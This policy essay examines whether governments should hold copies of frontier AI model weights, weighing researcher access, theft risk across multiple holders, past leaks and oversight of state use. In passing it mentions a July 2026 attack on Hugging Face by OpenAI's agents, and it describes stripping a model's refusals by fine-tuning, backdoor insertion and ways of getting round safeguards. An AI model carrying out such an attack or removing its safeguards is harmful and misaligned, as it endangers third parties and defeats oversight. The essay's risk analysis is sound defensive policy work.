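The trial also had limits that would matter more for a frontier model. Downloading activations could take 30 minutes. Models spread over several chips sometimes crashed, and every frontier model has to be spread this way. The service did not support dictionary learning, in which a second network learns to split activations into recognisable concepts. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, a fifteenth the size of Large 4.

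eDIF's models were public, so it never had to stop anyone from copying the weights. It is good evidence that researchers can study a model's internals remotely, but it provides no evidence about whether they can do so without learning a developer's secrets.

Anthropic once tried something closer to that. It offered selected developers a "steering" service that let them strengthen individual concepts inside Claude and see how its answers changed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek*. The developers got only some of the concepts Anthropic had identified, and Anthropic asked them to share their projects in return. The service would have been of little use to a researcher looking for something Anthropic had not already found.

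Even ordinary queries can be harder for outside researchers. In a comment on *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 forum post, one safety researcher complains that developers' cyber filters had become a "huge issue" for his group's work. The remedy is a version of the model with fewer filters. According to another comment, OpenAI gave METR such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Services for outside researchers may improve. A commenter argues that developers will increasingly want to protect their models from their own employees, who also fine-tune the models and inspect their internals. A company that builds a secure interface for thousands of employees can add a few hundred outside researchers at little extra cost.

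A government copy would still require this engineering. A ministry that held the weights for its universities could hardly give them to every research group, since each group would then hold a copy too. It would have to build its own protected service, without knowing the model as well as the developer does.

### How far open models can stand in

Researchers can perform all four operations on open-weight models without anyone's permission. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that open weights are enough for measuring and comparing models' behaviour. Studying a model's inner mechanisms may also require its training data or training code, which many developers of open-weight models don't publish. They consider closed models unsuitable for that work, but they define a closed model as one that takes in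 text and returns text, so their objection doesn't apply to a service that exposes a model's internals.

Some researchers prefer open weights partly because a closed product mixes the model with hidden instructions, filters and other software, so they can't tell which of them caused a behaviour. Missing information about training can also mislead them. Bucknall and Trager mention an author who attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had never had that training. With a copy of the weights, he could have studied the model without the hidden software, but he would still have needed the developer to tell him how it was trained.

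Some government research is about open models themselves. CAISI's mandate since 2025 includes looking for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems, as Hurel and colleagues quote it. It has evaluated DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi models, both developed in China. Because the weights are public, CAISI could run these models itself, without either company's cooperation and without sending its questions to servers in China, where the developer could have read them. Its findings apply to the weights, which anyone may build into a product, but not necessarily to the companies' own apps, which may add filters or collect users' data.

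Using an open model to learn about a closed one is riskier. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how well eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families can stand in for one another. They gave the models classification tasks and measured how strongly each one favoured its answer, then removed parts of the input one at a time. If removing a word greatly weakens the preference, the model was relying on that word.

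The models' answers matched much more closely than their reasons for them. Two models might label the same review as negative, one because of the word "broken" and the other because of "refund". The gap narrowed once Chlenski and colleagues took the correct answer into account, and it reversed for questions that both models got right. Some of the apparent agreement therefore comes from both models being correct rather than from their working in similar ways.

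They also found that attention patterns, which researchers can see only with access to a model's internals, were very similar across models but poorly predicted which words mattered. Removing words, which anyone can do through a remote connection, measured that directly. So deeper access does not always give a better explanation. But classification is a small part of what these models do, and the study doesn't show how closely they resemble each other on other tasks, such as planning a cyberattack.

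Methods carry over from open to closed models better than findings do. A team can develop a lie detector on Llama and then train a new one on Claude the same way, if Anthropic lets it read Claude's activations. It can't simply reuse the Llama detector, because activations mean different things in the two models. Showing that Claude has a particular hidden behavior requires evidence from Claude.

Open models have at least become more capable substitutes. In 2023, seven of the twelve interviewees mentioned abilities that only the largest models had, and the best open models were often too weak to show them. Open models are now only months behind the frontier, so a researcher who wants to study such an ability can usually wait for an open model that has it.

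### Questions the developer would not welcome

A developer can restrict or refuse any research on its servers, just as it can with testing, if it dislikes the questions being asked. This is the best argument for holding a copy of the weights.

Outside researchers can face tight limits, as they did when investigating the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

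With a copy of the weights, the investigators could have questioned the model for as long as they liked. But they also needed the records of what the agents had done in July, which were on OpenAI's machines and would not have come with the weights. The right to choose their own questions, see the records, query the model and publish would have helped them more, and OpenAI could have granted that without giving up the weights.

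Researchers can face pressure even when a developer grants them access. In the forum discussion, one participant suggests that evaluators should keep quiet about any special access so that others don't pester developers for the same. Others object strongly, because evaluators who stay silent can't complain publicly when their access is too limited. A group that depends on a developer's goodwill for its next project also has a reason to soften its criticism during the current one.

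Guaranteed terms would reduce this dependence. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that developers adopt safe harbours (promises not to sue or ban researchers who follow agreed rules) and that policymakers create an access programme run by an independent mediator. Bucknall and Trager similarly suggest a board, separate from the company's own research, to decide which projects get access.

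Such a programme would need firm rules to be reliable. The mediator would choose the projects, and the developer could object only on security grounds. The developer could not read the queries or end a project because of its results. It would have a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to repair a dangerous flaw before publication. A developer with something to hide might never agree to these terms voluntarily, so a government that cares about such research would probably have to write them into law or its purchasing contracts.

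If a developer broke the rules anyway, a copy of the weights would let the research continue. That is a reason for a government to keep the threat of compelled access, but a weak reason to take them from every developer in advance.

### Repeating an experiment years later

Research that relies on a remote service can also become impossible to reproduce when the developer changes or withdraws a model. Michaelov and colleagues cite a study in which scores on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody outside the company can check the result.

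They argue that a developer could largely solve this by letting researchers choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and giving some assurance that it will do both. They knew of no developer that did all three. The forum post also complains that developers have been unhelpful about giving outsiders access to retired models.

An archive could do this cheaply, because it would need chips only while somebody was running an experiment. Like an escrow deposit, it would have to include the serving software. It should also keep the system instructions and a record of the hardware. The developer could run the archive itself and publish a fingerprint of each model.

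A developer's archive might disappear with the developer, so a university or national library could hold a second, sealed copy, much like one in escrow. This would add a holder, but a year after retirement the model would probably be no more capable than the open models anyone can download, so a thief would gain less from stealing it. However, Kembery and colleagues warn that attackers might use an old, unprotected model to find ways around the safeguards of newer ones, and the file could still reveal trade secrets.

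Los Alamos's copy of o3 is already something like an archived model, but it sits on a classified network that outside researchers can't use. A public archive would serve them better, and the government wouldn't have to own it.

Researchers in allied countries have another reason to want a copy of the weights in their own country. The American order of June 2026 covered every foreign national, so a British scientist studying Fable 5 on Anthropic's servers would have lost access immediately, even if a research programme had promised it to her. She would need an open-weight model or an archived copy already in Britain to continue her work through such an order.

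## What does each additional holder of the weights cost?

A weapons laboratory, a public archive and an allied ministry may each have a reasonable case for one more copy of a model's weights. Each copy adds only a little to the risk of theft, so it is easy to overlook how much risk they add together. Nobody can take stolen weights back. A state that holds the weights and can retrain the model also escapes some outside control over how it uses them.

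### Why a theft can't be undone

A thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice. The owner also can't disable the stolen copy the way a bank can cancel a stolen card. Copying the 610 GB version of Mistral Large 4 over a connection of one gigabit a second would take about 80 minutes, and the thief could then make any number of further copies.

Like any other holder, a thief would need computers and a description of the model's architecture to run the model. RAND (2024), a study of weight security by the American research organisation, suggests that a thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. It estimates that running a model like GPT-4 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A state able to steal the weights could probably also find engineers to run them.

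The developer also can no longer see how the model is used. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic recently found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it could ban their accounts because the model ran on a system it oversees. It could not ban someone who ran a stolen copy. The thief would also run the model without the developer's filters and could fine-tune away many of its refusals.

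A stolen model loses its lead within months as open-weight models catch up. This limits the commercial damage more than the danger to security, because a model that can find flaws in a power station's software remains useful to an attacker until someone fixes those flaws.

In two past leaks, model weights seem to have escaped through someone outside the company who had received them legitimately. In February 2023, Meta gave LLaMA, then a leading language model, to approved outside researchers. Within about a week the full weights were on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server from which Meta could have had them deleted. Hurel and colleagues attribute that leak to human and technical errors made worse by weak protection. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. Its other example is a Mistral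 model that leaked in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer was responsible.

### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose that each holder has a probability *p* of losing its copy in a given year, and that one holder's loss makes another's neither more nor less likely. A single holder keeps its copy safe with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* holders all do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one of them loses its copy is therefore

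1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Nobody knows the true value of *p*, so the 2 per cent in this table is only an illustration.

| Holders | Chance of at least one loss in a year |
|---|---|
| One, at 2% | 2.0% |
| Three, each at 2% | 5.9% |
| Three at 2% and a weak one at 10% | 15.3% |
| Thirteen, each at 2% | 23.1% |

The three holders might be the developer, a cloud company and one government laboratory. If ten agencies also insisted on their own copies for classified tests, there would be thirteen holders.

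The weak holder adds about as much risk as five careful ones. Cutting its risk from 10 to 2 per cent would reduce the total from 15.3 to 7.8 per cent. If the three careful holders each halved their risk instead, the total would fall only to 12.7 per cent. Security spending therefore usually reduces the total most at the weakest holder, and refusing that holder a copy reduces it even more.

Real losses are not independent, because several holders may run the same serving software on the same kind of machine, so that one flaw exposes them all. They may also share passwords or a channel for transferring new versions. Hurel and colleagues describe how, in August 2025, attackers stole the access tokens of a chatbot called Drift and used them to take data from many companies that had connected it to their Salesforce accounts. A break-in at one holder of a model could similarly let attackers into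 another holder's systems.

Even if the risks aren't independent, the total risk is at least that of the weakest holder and at most the sum of all the holders' risks. For three holders at 2 per cent each, it lies between 2 and 6 per cent. Adding the weak holder, at 10 per cent, raises the range to between 10 and 16 per cent. The more the risks overlap, the closer the total is to the bottom of the range.

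Those limits assume that each holder's risk stays the same when others join, which may not be true against a determined attacker. A spy service that wants a particular model can compare everyone who has it and concentrate on the easiest target. An agency with average security might attract little interest until it holds the weights of a frontier model and a great deal afterward, so its past security record would make it look safer than it is.

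The risk also depends on how long each holder keeps its copy. At a steady 2 per cent a year, the risk over 30 days is about 0.17 per cent. If ten agencies each held a copy for 30 days and three holders kept theirs all year, the total risk would be 7.4 per cent, compared with 23.1 per cent if all thirteen kept theirs all year. This assumes that the agencies delete their copies after 30 days and that the risk is spread evenly over time. The risk may be uneven, since a holder that is still moving files and setting up machines is probably more exposed than one with an established routine.

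### Which kinds of access carry the most risk

Outsiders who never receive a copy of the weights can also help a model leak or be misused. Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access to a closed model would help an attacker. A high rating means the attack would be much harder without that access, medium means the access clearly helps, and low means it helps only indirectly. The table gives their ratings for sending queries, reading a model's internals and changing them.

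| What could go wrong | Queries | Read access | Write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Rebuilding its abilities from what the access reveals | Low | Medium | n/a |
| Tampering with the model | n/a | n/a | High |
| Getting round its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Using it to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
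| Stolen passwords or keys | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts permission | Medium | n/a | High |

Queries get a medium rating for theft because an attacker can train a new model on the answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models. Read access gets a high rating for theft because someone who can see the weights may be able to copy them. Hurel and colleagues consider write access the most dangerous overall because an attacker could insert a backdoor that affects everyone who later uses the model.

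These ratings are expert judgements based on three workshops and other consultations, with 39 experts in all, and on published research and known incidents. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and open to revision. Because the project left out government regulators, the ratings don't directly measure how safely a state would handle the same access.

Custody doesn't appear in the matrix either, but its risks can be roughly inferred from the four kinds of access it combines: queries, read access, write access and control of the machines. Hurel and colleagues rate the last of these, access to the computing infrastructure, as high risk for stolen credentials and for access that outlasts permission. If custody takes the worst rating that any of the four receives for each danger, it is high risk on seven of the eight. A well-guarded ministry may be safer than that suggests, though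 it would also face more capable attackers than a small evaluation company does.

Each holder must also protect the model's architecture and serving software, which may reveal techniques that competitors want. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge can't be isolated in one file as weights can, and that some of it can leak in a brief conversation or from a glance at a screen. Every engineer who learns to operate the model could therefore leak it, even without access to the weights.

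### How well the laboratories protect their own copies

In a 2024 study, RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights. One is to find an additional, less secure copy. RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker a system could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

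| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login, ordinary commercial security tools |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, checks on staff, two independent layers of defence |
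| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network outside production use, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations. It said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national-security community. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the measures in SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority.

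The most recent assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after Anthropic's Mythos appeared in 2026, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. That is probably some progress since May 2025, when Thiergart estimated in a talk, *Security*, that most laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some far behind. She co-leads a task force that helps American laboratories prepare for SL5, and she knows the companies well, but she stressed that the estimate was her own. Neither assessment is an audit, and the companies don't publish enough for outsiders to check them.

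If the assessments are right, the developers themselves would probably lose their weights to a strong state that made the theft a priority. Another copy would still add to the risk. When the existing holders have a combined risk *P* and a new holder has an independent risk *q*, the new holder adds (1 − *P*)*q*. A new holder with a 2 per cent risk adds 1.4 percentage points if *P* is 30 per cent, and 1.9 if *P* is 5.9 per cent. An extra copy therefore adds slightly less risk when the others are badly protected. That is a poor reason to add copies while the developers are trying to improve their security, because a laboratory that reached SL5 would gain little if an agency kept the same weights at SL3.

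More holders also mean more people with access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless very few people, perhaps in the low tens, are authorised to access them, though others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. If each of thirteen holders authorised 20 people, 260 people would have access, and no single employer could monitor them all.

### Is a government a safer holder than a laboratory?

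There is a serious case that a government could secure the weights better than a laboratory. A laboratory has to connect its most valuable models to the internet so that customers can use them. A classified facility can keep the weights on guarded machines with no outside connection, run by staff whose backgrounds the state has investigated. RAND asks for much of this at SL5, including protection equivalent to the standard for top secret intelligence. Laboratories would struggle to copy these measures. Thiergart says that American security clearances take too long for AI companies, many of whose engineers are not citizens, and that strict compartments between teams would slow their research too much.

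AI companies have also had breaches. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, reports that someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and that prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets in 2024. It concludes that the companies can't hold off foreign states without help. But it also lists the US State Department among recent victims of Chinese hackers.

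American intelligence agencies have lost digital tools that, like model weights, an enemy could copy and use. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix before the group released EternalBlue in April 2017, but many organisations had not installed the fix. The next month, criminal software called WannaCry used EternalBlue to infect 200,000 computers in 150 countries, by RAND's count. The public still doesn't know how the Shadow Brokers got the tools.

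The CIA's loss is closer to the case of an isolated facility. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, took hacking tools and documents from an internal agency network that was not connected to the internet. WikiLeaks began publishing them in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. The agency's own investigators found that it had learned of the theft only from WikiLeaks, and estimated that the stolen data amounted to between 180 GB and 34 TB. For comparison, the full-size weights of Mistral Large 4 take up 2.1 TB. The investigators also admitted that the agency might still not have known about the theft if the thief had given the material to a foreign state instead of publishing it.

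An air gap, the lack of any outside connection, protects against attackers who come over the internet, but much less against an insider who can carry a drive out. Outsiders can sometimes get past it too. The Stuxnet program damaged centrifuges in an Iranian plant that was cut off from the internet, most likely after somebody brought it in on a portable drive. RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks as a method of attack. But getting terabytes of data out is harder than getting a small program in, and a facility can watch for large transfers.

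These cases show that classification and isolation don't by themselves bring the risk close to zero. They don't show that governments are worse than laboratories at keeping secrets, because agencies keep enormous numbers of them and nobody can calculate a rate of loss from a few famous failures. Hacking tools are also harder to protect than weights in one respect, because a spy has to put them on other people's computers to use them, whereas weights can stay in one room. LLaMA leaked under a much more casual arrangement, in which Meta relied on a large number of researchers to keep the file to themselves. A single guarded site should do far better.

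Even if a government were the safer holder, its copy would add to the total risk, because the developer would keep its own. If the developer's risk were 10 per cent and the government's 1 per cent, the total would be 10.9 per cent. A government copy would reduce the risk only if it replaced a less secure one, for example if a ministry took over from a less secure contractor that then deleted its weights.

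The state can help more by lending its expertise to the laboratories. The Cipher Brief recommends that intelligence agencies warn developers about specific threats and publish guidance for protecting unreleased models. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme to bring American AI to that level. Neither proposal requires the government to hold its own copy of the weights.

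### What happens to outside checks on the state

A government that uses a model through a company depends on people it doesn't employ. The developer decides what the model will refuse, and a contractor's staff may notice if something looks illegal. These checks are imperfect, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude after delivery. But if a government holds the weights and can retrain the model, most of the remaining checks disappear, because an agency could train away a refusal and use the retrained model without telling anyone outside the agency.

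This matters because large abuses of power have usually required many people to cooperate. Suppose a government wanted to read 10 million private messages a day. If each official read 200 an hour for eight hours, it would need 6,250 officials, some of whom might object, resign or talk to a journalist. A model could read the same messages, at 200 tokens each, for no more than $10,000 a day at the running cost RAND estimated in 2024. If the model refused, the government would need someone to change it, and if it held the weights, a few of its own engineers could do it.

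Open-weight models already make this possible, so the danger exists even if a government doesn't hold a closed model's weights. Access to frontier weights would add most to it where open models fall short, such as in breaking into opposition groups' computers or running a long operation with little human help.

The usual reply is that elected governments, not firms, should decide how the state uses its tools. Voters can remove a government, a legislature can cut off its money and a court can order it to stop. The public has no such power over the head of an AI company, who answers mainly to investors and may change the company's rules or sell it. Nobody expects an aircraft manufacturer to approve each mission. Letting a few companies veto what a democracy does to defend itself would also be a worrying concentration of power. The complaint is even stronger for an ally, whose citizens have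 no vote in the developer's country.

I think the reply is right about who should set the limits. It is less convincing as an argument for custody, because voters and courts can act only on what they know, and military and intelligence work is largely secret. The public learned of the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" because a company was in a position to refuse it. Had the Pentagon already held the weights and retrained the model itself, there would have been no negotiation and perhaps no lawsuit. Custody also gives power to the agency that has the machines, but not to the legislature that is supposed to supervise it, unless the law gives the legislature a role.

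Such a law could replace the company's check with a public one. It could forbid particular uses and require an independent inspector to approve any retraining that removes a safeguard. The key to the weights could be split, as in the enclave design described earlier, so that the agency would need the inspector's half to load a new version. Commanders could still use the approved version without asking anyone, which would meet the objection that a soldier under attack can't wait for permission. These limits could be enforced only if the agency worked inside an enclave or under constant supervision, since anyone who can copy the decrypted weights no longer needs the inspector.

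Nobody can properly weigh the risk of theft or the loss of control until someone outside the executive knows which copies of the weights exist and who holds them. An inspector or legislature would find this hard to establish in the United States at present. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models leaves it unclear whether developers may share their models with foreign governments.
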